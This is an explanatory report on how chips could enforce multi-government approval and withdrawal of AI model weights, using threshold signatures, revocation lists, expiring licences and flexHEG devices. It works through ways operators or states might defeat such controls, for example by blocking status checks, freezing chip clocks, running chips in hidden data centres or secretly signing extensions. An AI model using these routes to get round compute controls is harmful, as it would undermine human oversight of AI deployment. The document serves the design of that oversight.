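Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for a flexHEG device that counts signatures on firmware updates. The same steps could be used to approve weights. The device stores a list of approvers, their public keys and the number of signatures required, k. It hashes the update and goes through the attached signatures one by one. It skips any from a name that is not on the list or that it has already counted, and checks the rest against the approvers' keys. It accepts the update once it finds k valid signatures, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

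Ignoring repeated names stops one approver from signing three times to satisfy a 3-of-5 rule. But the pseudocode compares names, not keys, so if the list contained the same key under two names, one signature would count twice. Keys that should be distinct are sometimes shared. Hundreds of PC products, for example, shipped with an AMI test key. Whoever compiles the list should check that all the keys differ.

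Firmware updates need a rule at least as strict as the one for approvals. Requiring three signatures on each approval achieves little if the manufacturer alone can sign firmware that lowers the requirement to one. Petrie and Aarne suggest different signature thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a setting within an agreed range.

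### Splitting a key with a polynomial

Shamir secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a single key among the approvers as n shares. Any k shares recover the key, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1.

Suppose the secret is the number 6 and any three of five approvers should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret becomes the constant term of a parabola, and the other two coefficients are random, here 3 and 5:

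f(x) = 6 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

Suppose a secret is split among five approvers so that any three can recover it, using the polynomial f(x) = 6 + 3x + 5x² modulo 17. The secret is f(0) = 6. Approver 1 receives f(1) = 14, and approver 2 receives f(2), which is 32, or 15 modulo 17. Approvers 3, 4 and 5 receive 9, 13 and 10.

Any three approvers can recover f(0) by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which approvers take part. For approvers 1, 2 and 3 they are 3, −3 and 1:

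3·14 − 3·15 + 1·9 = 42 − 45 + 9 = 6

By combining their shares, approvers 1 and 2 can work out only that the secret equals f(3) − 3. All 17 possible values of f(3) are equally likely, so all 17 possible values of the secret are too. Real keys work the same way, but with a modulus of about 76 digits.

Recovering the key like this would put all of it on one machine, whose owner could copy it. A threshold signature avoids this problem because k holders of key shares produce it jointly, without ever assembling the whole key. The result is a single signature that looks like an ordinary one.

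### How FROST produces a joint signature

FROST is a threshold scheme that Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify in full. It produces Schnorr signatures, whose arithmetic is easy to share. A Schnorr signer working alone has a private key s and picks a fresh random number r for each message. The signer computes R, the public counterpart of r, in the same way that the public key is the counterpart of s. Hashing R, the public key and the message gives a number c. The signature consists of R and

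z = r + c·s

Since s is only multiplied by c and added to r, each approver can compute part of z from its own share.

Before they can sign, the approvers need shares of a key that nobody has seen. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation outside the protocol but describe one option, a trusted dealer who creates the key, hands out the shares and deletes the original. Rival governments are unlikely to agree on a dealer, because a dealer who kept a copy could sign alone. The alternative is distributed key generation. In the usual method, each of the five approvers makes up its own random parabola, privately sends each of the others one point on it and keeps one point for itself. Each approver then adds up its five points to get its share of the joint key.

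The joint key is the sum of the five approvers' constant terms, modulo 17. If the terms were 2, 9, 4, 15 and 10, the sum would be 40, so the key would be 6. Each approver knows only its own term, so none of them can calculate the key this way.

A dishonest approver could send points that do not lie on a single parabola, and some groups of three would later fail to produce valid signatures. Paul Feldman devised a test for this in 1987. Connolly and colleagues include it in their dealer version, but it also works without a dealer. Each approver publishes the public counterparts of its three coefficients. Nobody can work out the coefficients from these counterparts, but anyone can add the counterparts or multiply them by known numbers. Each recipient can therefore calculate the public counterpart its point should have and check that the point it received matches. The approvers must stop if any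 point fails this check or if they have received different published values.

Signing takes two rounds, with a coordinator who passes messages but holds no secrets. In the first round, each participating approver generates two random numbers and sends the coordinator their public counterparts. In the second, the coordinator sends everyone the approval and the full list of these public values. Each approver checks that its own values are on the list and merges its two random numbers into one, using a hash that covers the approval and the list. It then computes c and returns

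z_i = r_i + c·w_i·s_i

where r_i is the merged random number, w_i the weight and s_i the approver's share. The coordinator adds up the answers to get z and checks the signature before publishing it.

The small example shows that this works. Suppose c is 2 and the merged random numbers are 4, 7 and 9:

| Approver | Share | Weight | Answer | Modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3 | 4 + 2·3·14 = 88 | 3 |
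| 2 | 15 | −3 | 7 − 2·3·15 = −83 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 + 2·1·9 = 27 | 10 |

The answers add up to 15. The three random numbers add up to 20, which is 3 modulo 17, so someone who held the whole key and used that sum would also get 3 + 2·6 = 15.

The merging step protects against an attack on earlier schemes that used answers from several sessions to forge a signature. In FROST, the hash ties each answer to one approval and one list. An approver must also never reuse random numbers, because the others could then work out that approver's share.

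One version of FROST produces signatures that pass the normal check for Ed25519, a widely used signature format, so a chip would need no special circuitry to check them. But a FROST signing session fails if any of the chosen approvers sends a wrong answer or none at all. The coordinator can identify a wrong answer by checking it against that approver's public information, and then start again with a different group. If two of five approvers were obstructive, only one of the ten possible groups of three would succeed.

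Connolly and colleagues also recommend that participants check what they are signing, because an intruder who controlled the coordinator could otherwise obtain a signature on a false approval without stealing any key shares. Each government should therefore read the approval itself before signing.

### Visible signers, changing members and storage

Separate signatures show who approved a model. If a false approval appears, investigators know which keys to examine, and a parliament can ask its government why it signed. A threshold signature looks the same whichever approvers made it. The coordinator knows who took part but might not tell the truth. Some governments might prefer this anonymity, because rivals could not punish them for a particular approval.

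A threshold key makes it easier to change the group of approvers. With separate keys, replacing an approver means changing the list on every chip, and chips that miss the update will keep counting the former approver's signature. The holders of a threshold key can instead create new shares of the same key for the new group. The public key stays the same, so the chips need no update. This would work even for chips that store their trust anchor in read-only memory.

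However, the old shares still work together, so a former member and two others could still sign if they had all kept theirs. To prevent this, at least three of the original five would have to delete their shares, and they would find it hard to prove that they had.

The extra storage needed for separate keys and signatures rarely matters. Five Ed25519 keys take up 160 bytes and three signatures take up 192, compared with 32 bytes for the single key and 64 for the single signature in a threshold scheme. The overhead might matter in one design that Ansari describes, which spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which verifies licences itself. A 3-of-5 rule would mean storing 50,000 keys instead of 10,000, and every block would have to check three signatures instead of one.

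Separate signatures are easier to schedule than a joint FROST signature. Beijing could sign on Monday and Paris on Thursday, each at its own ceremony. FROST needs two rounds of messages, and each approver has to keep its random numbers secret between them. If every site kept its key share offline, staff would have to hold two sessions or prepare the first-round values in advance.

FROST also weakens the defence against hidden messages, because the approvers' random numbers make its signatures different every time. Connolly and colleagues warn that deriving those numbers from a fixed formula could expose the key. The last approver to send its first-round values could keep trying new ones until the joint signature hid a short message. Threshold versions of BLS, another signature scheme, avoid this because BLS allows only one valid signature per message. However, the chip would have to support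 BLS.

### NIST's work on threshold schemes

Chip designers usually prefer to build in signature schemes approved by a standards body. The FROST specification is an informational document from a research group, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the government's cryptographic standards, is still collecting proposals for threshold schemes. NIST lists its notes on threshold versions of Schnorr signatures and EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, as having been in draft since August 2022.

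In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit threshold schemes with full specifications, open-source code and performance tests. Joint signatures of a type that NIST has already standardised must pass the usual verification. The call also asks designers to discuss how their schemes would recover after an attacker obtained some of the key shares. NIST will use the submissions as reference material for future recommendations, so a standard could still be years away.

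Teams must present a preview before submitting a full package. NIST lists 60 previews from three rounds, the last of which ended on 13 October 2026. They include FROST, which does not resist quantum computers, and at least three schemes for ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard designed to resist them. Two of those three ML-DSA previews disclose patents or pending patents that may apply. As of 20 November, NIST had not confirmed the deadlines for full packages.

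Counting separate signatures avoids most of this uncertainty, because each approver can use a signature scheme that NIST has already standardised. The chip would need more storage for ML-DSA, but five keys at its middle security level, at 1,952 bytes each, take up less than ten kilobytes.

### Forging an approval and blocking one

Under either method, any k approvers can forge an approval, and so can an attacker who controls k keys or shares. Any n − k + 1 approvers can block one, because they leave only k − 1 to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, raising k makes forgery harder but blocking easier.

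Suppose there are five approvers, each with a 5 per cent chance of compromise in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when an approval is due. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least three approvers is

10·0.05³·0.95² + 5·0.05⁴·0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The first term is the chance that exactly three approvers are compromised, and its coefficient is ten because there are ten ways to choose three approvers out of five. The other terms cover four and five compromised approvers. Replacing 0.05 with 0.1 in the formula gives the chance that absences block an approval.

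| Rule | Approvers needed to forge | Approvers needed to block | Chance of forgery | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, the risk of forgery and the risk that absences will block signing are both low. But a forgery may put a dangerous model into use, whereas an absence usually only causes a delay, so the 4-of-5 rule may be better for new models.

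Adding approvers can reduce the risks of both forgery and blockage. A 4-of-7 rule has a 0.02 per cent chance of forgery and a 0.27 per cent chance of blockage, if the two new members are as careful and reliable as the first five. Negotiations would take longer with seven members.

Separate keys allow more complicated rules. For example, chips could require signatures from the United States, China and at least one of three other approvers. A plain threshold signature cannot express this rule because it treats all shares alike. The chance of forgery would be about 0.04 per cent and the chance of blockage about 19 per cent, mostly because the absence of either the United States or China would block approval.

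### When approvers fail together

The figures in the table are too optimistic if one event can compromise several approvers at once. Suppose all five use the same model of HSM, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw that works on all of them. The chance of forgery under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Requiring all five signatures would barely help, because the same flaw would give the attacker every key.

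The approvers could buy HSMs from different makers. If two bought from one maker, two from another and the fifth from a third, no single maker's flaw would expose three keys. They should also use different signing software and different administrators, to avoid DigiNotar's mistake of protecting eight servers with one password.

If approvers sign separately, they could use different algorithms, so breaking one algorithm would expose only the keys that relied on it. A threshold signature uses the same algorithm for everyone, so an attacker who broke it could forge approvals without any key shares.

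Independent keys do not protect against errors in evidence that all the approvers rely on. If one laboratory tests the model and one program computes the manifest, five governments may sign the same mistake. Several approvers can also face the same political pressure; for example, three allies that depend on the United States for chips might all give in to the same demand. One event can also make several approvers unavailable, as when the pandemic kept ICANN's crypto officers at home in 2020.

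The chip that counts the signatures could be another shared weakness. If one country makes it, a hidden flaw could let that country's forgeries through, however many signatures the rule requires. *Part III* of the flexHEG reports (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests using two guarantee processors, built to the same specification by rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A flaw in one processor could then let a false approval through only if the other had the same flaw, though a fault in either could stop the device. The blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so the report suggests nesting enclosures made by different blocs. In its illustration, the cost rises from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of the AI chip.

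### Vetoes and renewal in the flexHEG proposal

Aarne and Petrie also examine how states could share control of the rules that flexHEG devices enforce, such as a ban on training very large models without safety checks. In their basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs are the approvers, and all must sign every change. This protects each approver, since the others cannot change the rules to harm it. But a new restriction then needs the consent of even the approver least worried about the risk. Adding more approvers makes it more likely that at least one will see no need for the restriction.

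This effect reverses when parties approve weights, because each signature grants permission. If every party must sign, the most cautious one decides whether a model may run, or perhaps the one that would gain most from delaying a competitor.

States could instead vote, with larger states holding more votes and some companies perhaps having one too. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand enough votes to block a change on its own. Otherwise, the other states could vote to slow down a type of chip that it depends on, or force it to share technology. If a change needed 67 of 100 votes, a state would need 34 to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k (total votes minus votes needed), or 33, but the remaining 67 votes would be enough to pass the change. They also see an argument for letting a supermajority restrain one state, since this could prevent any country from gaining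 too much power. States might accept this if they did not know which of them would be outvoted.

Small states would have little reason to join a system run entirely by large ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of small states could act as one approver. A threshold signature would suit such a bloc. The chips would store one key for each large state and one for the bloc, and the bloc could admit or expel members without changing the chips.

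#### The risk of a hostage

In this arrangement, each version of the rules expires after a few months, so chip owners have to install the next one. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version in time, every device locks, and a single approver could demand concessions in return for its signature. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

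Their remedy is to require fewer approvers to extend the current rules than to change them. If a single approver could extend them, nobody could pressure the others by refusing to sign an extension. But if all the approvers signed stricter rules after discovering a new danger, one of them could also secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of its own data centres. The chips there would have a valid extension and no way to detect that new rules existed.

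Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to prevent this. The simplest is to require a majority for extensions, but with three approvers, any two could threaten the third by refusing to extend. Alternatively, chips could prove which version they were running through remote attestation, and block any return to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a hidden data centre.

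The most ambitious remedy is to keep each approver's private key in a flexHEG device that puts a serial number or date on everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions. Backups complicate this, because a second device holding the same key could sign a conflicting version unless the two shared a record of what they had signed. Petrie and Aarne also note that proving an approver did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

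A public log would be simpler. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it was in a log co-signed by several governments, the approver could not keep the extension secret.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. They argue that AI development may affect everyone so much that it should require the consent of all the major parties. In that case, a dispute should stop research but not systems already in use. Chips that run finished models could fall back on permanent basic rules that prevent their use for research. These rules would be very hard to build into early devices, and major states would probably still refuse to risk losing frontier research indefinitely.

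### Different rules for approving, renewing and withdrawing

Different decisions about approving weights could also require different numbers of signatures. Wrongly signing a new approval is the most dangerous mistake because nobody may have examined the model properly, whereas a model whose approval is wrongly renewed has at least passed an evaluation. Wrongly withdrawing an approval makes the model unavailable until the approvers restore it, which could be expensive but is reversible.

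Absences matter more for renewals because they come up often. If approvals last six months, a model in use for three years needs five renewals. With the same 10 per cent chance of absence, the chance that at least one renewal is late is about 93 per cent under unanimity, 35 per cent under a 4-of-5 rule and 4 per cent under a 3-of-5 rule. Approvers could reduce these figures by starting a month early, but it still makes sense to require fewer signatures for a renewal than for a new approval.

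Lowering the renewal threshold to one signature would not make sense, because the developer's home government could then renew the approval indefinitely, and expiry would no longer protect anyone against a model that the other four parties considered dangerous.

The number of signatures needed to withdraw an approval should depend on the number needed to grant one. Suppose an approval needs three of five signatures and a withdrawal needs two. Two governments that opposed a model could withdraw its approval the day after the other three signed it, so in practice a model would need the support of four governments. To avoid this, if an approval needs k of n signatures, a withdrawal should need at least n − k + 1, the number that could have blocked the approval. With a 4-of-5 rule for approvals, that number is two.

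One consistent set of rules for five approvers would be:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker could force it in a given year | Chance that absences prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve new weights | 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| Renew an approval | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Withdraw an approval | 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |

Two governments that opposed a renewal could still end the approval by withdrawing it, so requiring fewer signatures for renewals than for new approvals mainly prevents absences from shutting down a model. Chips would have to reject any renewal of a withdrawn approval, because otherwise three approvers could undo the withdrawal by renewing. Restoring the model should take four signatures, the same as a new approval.

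The weak point is the 2.3 per cent chance that an attacker could withdraw approvals, because the same two keys could withdraw all of them at once. Two hostile governments could also withdraw all the approvals for a rival's models. Chips could limit the damage by accepting only a few withdrawals a month with two signatures and requiring a third signature for any more. That would not protect a developer with a single important model, but separate signatures would at least show who had withdrawn the model's approval.

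Aarne and Petrie suggest that an operating licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so all of those states would have to refuse before it stopped. This makes a whole chip much harder to disable, which is reasonable because losing it would stop everything its owner runs on it. Applied to a single model, the same rule would let one friendly government keep the model running even if all the others refused.

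They also suggest that chips could permanently allow some computations that the authorities had approved, such as running a model confirmed to be safe. A hospital using such a model would not have to worry about vetoes or stolen keys. But if someone later found a dangerous use for the model, even a unanimous vote could not withdraw the approval.

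## Withdrawing an approval from chips in use

Once enough approvers have signed a withdrawal, it still has to reach the chips, usually through an operator who may depend on the model. A regulator cannot switch off the servers, as Anthropic could in June 2026, so the outcome depends on what a chip does when no message arrives.

A chip that cannot check whether an approval is still valid can either keep running the model (failing open) or stop (failing closed). If chips fail open, an operator can keep a withdrawn model running by blocking the check. If they fail closed, a broken network link can stop a model that is still approved.

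### One model or a whole signer

To withdraw one model's approval, the signer publishes a signed statement naming that approval, and every other model keeps running. Withdrawing trust in a signer invalidates everything it has signed. The signer can't be relied on to withdraw that trust itself, because an intruder who holds its key can sign statements too. The holder of the root key can withdraw a stolen working key's certificate, but if the root key is stolen, somebody has to change the trust anchor in the chips.

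Each fine-tuned or quantized version of a model has its own approval. If evaluators find that the original model is dangerous, the versions derived from it probably are too, and the signer would have to find and withdraw the approval for each one. If each approval named the model that its version was derived from, one withdrawal could cover the whole family.

A chip also has to keep checking for a withdrawal while the model is running. If it checks only when it loads the weights, an operator can avoid the check for months by not restarting the model.

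### Four ways to deliver a withdrawal

**Revocation lists.** The signer publishes a numbered list of withdrawn approvals on a fixed schedule, say daily, even when nothing has changed. The operator passes the list to the chip. The chip verifies the signature, rejects the list if its number is lower than one it has already accepted, and then checks whether its own model's approval is on the list. If the signer issues a thousand approvals a year and withdraws one in twenty, ten years of withdrawals take up 16 kilobytes. The chip needs no network connection, since someone can bring the list in on a memory stick. It must, however, store the last list number where the operator cannot reset it.

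A chip with only that number fails open, because it keeps using its old list if the operator delivers no new ones. A chip that also has a clock could refuse to run once its list is more than 30 days old. It would then fail closed, and each new list would in effect renew every approval not on it.

In an **online status check**, the chip sends the approval's serial number and a fresh random number to the signer's server. The server signs an answer, "good" or "withdrawn", that includes the random number, so an operator can't replay an old answer. The security blog ImperialViolet (2014) described this replay attack on the web, where an attacker can save a "good" answer from before a revocation and present it until it expires, usually some days later. The chip needs a two-way connection but no clock. Its designer has to decide whether the chip accepts or rejects the approval when no answer comes.

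**Expiry with renewal.** Each approval has an expiry date, and the signer issues a new approval if it still approves of the model. To withdraw approval, the signer stops renewing it, and the chip refuses to run the model once the current approval expires. The chip needs a clock that the operator cannot change, since anyone who can turn the clock back can use an expired approval forever. A chip could refuse any date earlier than the latest one it has seen in a signed message, but an operator could still freeze the clock at that date.

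Petrie and Aarne suggest that a flexHEG device could count processor cycles instead of keeping time. A cycle counter measures use, so an operator could leave a chip idle and save up its allowance for later. They think requiring usage reports might reduce this risk.

**A fresh licence for each period of use.** Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. It works in five steps:

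1. When the chip powers on, each block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. The chip sends the nonces out, probably through its owner, to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for each nonce and sends it back.
4. The block verifies the licence and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and at zero the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

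The blocks fail closed and need no clock. An old licence is useless because it matches an old nonce. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

These licences control whether the chip can compute at all, and Petrie leaves licences for particular weights to future work. The periodic licences that Petrie and Aarne propose for flexHEG may offer a shortcut. They state the lowest firmware version that may keep running, and they could state the lowest acceptable revocation list number in the same way. An operator would then have to load the latest withdrawals to get another week of use.

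The methods also make very different demands on the signer's key:

| Method | What the chip must have | If the operator blocks every message | Signatures per year for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | A stored list number that cannot go down | The model keeps running, unless a clock makes old lists invalid | 365, with one list a day |
| Online status check | A two-way connection and a source of random numbers | The designer chooses | 365 million, with one check per chip per day |
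| Expiry with renewal | A clock the operator cannot change | The model stops at expiry | About 400, for 100 models renewed quarterly |
| Fresh licences | A source of random numbers, a usage counter and a two-way path | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | 730 billion, with 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day |

The last figure, about 23,000 signatures a second, uses the fleet that Petrie assumes when calculating the odds of a repeated nonce. At that rate, the licensing key would have to be online in many HSMs at once. The issuer could reduce the load to 23 signatures a second by arranging each chip's nonces in a hash tree and signing only the root, but every block would then have to check a path up the tree. Revocation lists and renewals need so few signatures that the signer could make them at ceremonies with an offline key, although a daily list would require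 a daily ceremony.

Operators of isolated data centres would find the fourth method hardest to accept. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and concedes that operators may worry about other data leaving by the same route. Petrie and Aarne suggest bringing licences in through a data diode, which lets data flow only one way. This works for dated licences but not for licences issued in response to a nonce, because the diode would stop the nonce from getting out.

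To handle network failures, Petrie proposes making each licence last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage as a backup. Long licences do not help after a power cut, because the cut resets every allowance to zero. A data centre that lost its power and network in the same storm would have no working chips until it regained contact with the issuer.

### What browsers did when no answer came

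The web has tried the first three methods. For years browsers checked each certificate with a CA's status server, and generally accepted the certificate if the server didn't respond. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls this "soft fail". An attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the status check too, which is why ImperialViolet (2012) compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

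An approval check that failed open, letting the chip run the weights whenever it couldn't reach the status server, would be even weaker than a web browser's certificate check that did the same. The chip's operator controls its network connection and can disconnect it, without having to get between a victim and the server as a web attacker does.

Most of the web is now abandoning status servers. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, switched off its service on 6 August 2025, when it was handling about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query told the CA which site someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Google's CA planned to follow but postponed the change until 1 May 2026 for customers who still depended on the service (Google Trust Services, *OCSP Support Update*,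 2025). A status server for approvals would have the same privacy problem, since its operator could see which data centre was running which model, and when.

Firefox now downloads the revocations instead. The CAs that Mozilla trusts publish about 3,000 revocation lists, totalling 300 megabytes. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox compresses them to an average of 300 kilobytes a day by building the file from the revoked certificates that appear in the public transparency logs. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks certificates against it without contacting anyone. Chrome's equivalent used twice the bandwidth and covered about 1 per cent of the four million revoked certificates. Mozilla includes them all because roughly half have no stated reason, so nobody can pick out the dangerous ones.

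A signer of weights could likewise deliver the whole list in advance, so that the chip never has to send a query. A list of a few hundred entries would not need compression.

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, published a ballot to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). A browser that doesn't receive notice of a revocation will then trust the revoked certificate for less than seven weeks.

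### Why five-day deadlines are hard to meet

Under the forum's rules, a certificate authority has five days to revoke certificates that break its own written policy, even if the certificates are harmless. Two recent cases began with clerical mistakes.

In July 2024 Microsoft's CA introduced an error about one technical field while reformatting its policy document, according to Microsoft PKI Services' *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829*. The certificates had not changed, but they no longer matched the document. When an outside researcher pointed out the mismatch in April 2025, it affected 100.3 million certificates, about 75 million of them unexpired. Revoking them together would have produced revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, and Microsoft feared that software would time out or reject good certificates.

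It therefore revoked them in weekly batches, starting on 28 May. By late August it had revoked 7.6 million, while another 36.9 million had expired. Microsoft had also considered revoking the certificates of its own issuing CAs, which would have needed only a few list entries, but it could not because it had no standby CAs ready for its customers. Some customers had also written software that accepted only one particular certificate, so replacing it would have broken their systems.

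HARICA, a Greek CA that serves many European universities, revoked 63,525 certificates in July 2026, less than two hours before its deadline. Its policy said that it would drop a certificate feature by 15 June, and it had not updated that date after Chrome postponed the change. According to HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026), a complaint arrived at 15:07 on 15 July, and staff confirmed the problem three minutes later. They spent more than four days notifying customers and issuing replacements, then revoked the certificates between 12:55 and 13:12 on 20 July.

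While reviewing that incident, Google's Chrome team noticed another mismatch. HARICA had stopped including the address of its status server in certificates, as other CAs were doing, but its policy still required the address. On 21 July HARICA (2026) warned its customers that it would revoke the affected certificates on 25 July. About 235,000 certificates were affected. CESNET, the Czech academic network, warned in *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) that administrators had just renewed some of them because of the first incident.

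Two days before the deadline, 71 per cent of the affected domain names had new certificates. In its progress report, HARICA (2026) said that about 1,500 certificates could not be replaced automatically. Its systems had slowed down because many customers rushed to renew by hand just as automatic replacement was starting, and some ended up with duplicates. The German computing centre GWDG told its users in *Replacement of Affected Server Certificates Required by 25 July 2026* (2026) that services without a new certificate might become unavailable.

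HARICA stressed that none of its certificates had been unsafe. In the public discussion of HARICA's report, Google's team called the incidents entirely avoidable and blamed poor automatic checks of certificates against policy, rather than overly rigid revocation duties. Both points seem fair. A rule that CAs can waive whenever they judge a fault harmless would soon mean little, but customers had to deal with the consequences of these errors and got no extra security.

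A signer of weights would be able to publish a withdrawal as quickly as HARICA's 17 minutes, and the list would never approach Microsoft's 600 megabytes. Replacing a model would be much harder than replacing a certificate, since a new certificate does the same job as the old one. A hospital whose model loses its approval may need a different model, and may have to retest its software. Like Microsoft's customers with their fixed certificates, it may have built a product around one exact version.

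The signer could put an effective date in each withdrawal. Approval for a model that helps people build weapons would end at once, while an approval with a clerical error would stay valid for, say, 60 days so that it could be corrected. Operators would press for the later date every time, so the signer should decide in advance which kinds of problem allow a delay.

### Secure Boot's list of forbidden software

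PCs are a closer parallel to AI chips, because the firmware does the check and the revocation list is stored on the device. UEFI Secure Boot has a list of forbidden boot software, called dbx, alongside its list of trusted keys. Boot loader signatures effectively do not expire, so dbx is the main way to stop an old, flawed boot loader from running.

The revocation list, dbx, sits in a small memory on the motherboard, typically with room for about 32 kilobytes. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the boot loader that most Linux distributions use. Blocking the vulnerable versions took three certificates and about 150 hashes, or roughly 10 kilobytes, nearly a third of the space. Linux developers then gave each boot component a generation number. The PC stores only the lowest acceptable number for each component, and raising it blocks every older version at once. An approval system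 could number the versions of a model this way. It could also remove entries for approvals that have expired, which dbx cannot do.

Updates to these lists have broken working machines. In February 2020 Microsoft released an update that blocked another company's flawed boot software, then withdrew it days later because some PCs froze. In August 2024 a Windows update raised the generation numbers and stopped Linux from starting on some PCs that had both systems installed. Microsoft had meant to skip PCs with both systems but failed to detect some of them.

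Fear of such failures has also delayed important revocations. In January 2022 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows boot manager but did not add the old copies to dbx. Malware called BlackLotus then installed an old, validly signed copy on fully updated PCs and used the flaw to get past Secure Boot. Microsoft published a revocation in May 2023 but left it off by default because it would have stopped existing recovery discs and backups from starting. A signer of weights would face the same pressure if its withdrawals ever disabled models by mistake, because operators and regulators would become reluctant to use withdrawals.

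### Ninety days against a missed renewal

Suppose approvals last 90 days and a chip in an isolated building receives no other signal. If the signer withdraws the model, the chip can still run it until its current approval expires. That takes 89 days if the withdrawal comes the day after a renewal, and one day if it comes the day before the next renewal is due. If renewals are spread evenly across chips, they can run the model for 45 more days on average, and about two-thirds of them could still run it after a month.

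Renewing early lengthens the wait for an approval to lapse. If the signer delivers each 90-day renewal 30 days before the old approval expires, to allow for delays, the operator always has between 30 and 120 days of permission left, or 75 on average.

Shorter approvals reduce the wait but create more chances to miss a renewal. If each renewal independently has a 1 per cent chance of arriving too late, the figures are:

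| Approval lasts | Longest run after withdrawal | Average run | Renewals per year | Chance of at least one missed renewal in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 4 | 4% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 12 | 11% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 52 | 41% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 365 | 97% |

The harm from a missed renewal depends on how the model is used. A company whose chatbot stops for a morning loses some business. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency scans has to send them all to radiologists, who may not have time to read them. A power grid operator that uses a model to balance supply and demand has to switch to another method within minutes. If one approval covered all chips, it would expire everywhere at once, so a late signature could stop the model in every hospital that uses it.

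A simple formula shows how the two harms trade off. Let p be the chance that the signer withdraws the model in a given year, q the chance of missing any one renewal, and r the harm of one missed renewal, measured in days of harm from running the withdrawn model. If approvals last T days, the expected harm per year is

p·T/2 + (365/T)·q·r

The first term grows with T and the second shrinks. The total is smallest when

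T = √(730·q·r/p)

Suppose p is 2 per cent and q is 1 per cent. If a missed renewal does as much harm as ten days of running the withdrawn model, the best approval length is about 60 days. For a hospital, where a missed renewal might do as much harm as a thousand days of running it, the best length is about 600 days. These numbers are invented, and p and r are hard to estimate for a new model. But the best length changes slowly because it depends on a square root, so a missed renewal has to be a hundred times worse to justify an approval ten times longer.

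The formula also suggests that hospitals and grids would do better to make renewal more reliable than to use long approvals. Cutting the chance of a missed renewal from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would bring the best approval length back to 60 days. Sites could request renewals weeks ahead, accept them by more than one route, and stagger expiry dates so that they do not all stop at once. A second approved model from another developer, already tested and installed, would also keep them running if the first model's approval were actually withdrawn, which more reliable renewal cannot do.

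### Approvals that nobody could withdraw

Some approvals could instead be permanent, so that a hospital would not depend on the approvers' continued consent. In one of the two versions of this idea in the flexHEG proposals, a device whose rules expire falls back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie suggest that early rules might last a month, so that approvers could fix bugs quickly, and that later rules could last longer once the firmware was stable. They compare the basic rules to a bill of rights because those rules would always permit computation below a certain scale. This would prevent anyone from using the system to suppress small models everywhere.

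In Petrie and Aarne's version, the fallback slows the chip but never stops it. The right speed is hard to set. If it is too high, operators will hardly notice that their rules have expired and the approvers will lose their leverage over them, while a speed that is too low is almost the same as locking the chip. The right speed also changes over time, because better algorithms let the same amount of computation produce a more dangerous model.

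The other version is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. Aarne and Petrie note that this needs no special mechanism, because if nobody forces updates, owners will install only those that let them do more. They imagine governments responding to a serious accident by banning all large computations on new chips, then adding exceptions for workloads they have found to be safe. For weights, the equivalent is a list of approvals that can only grow.

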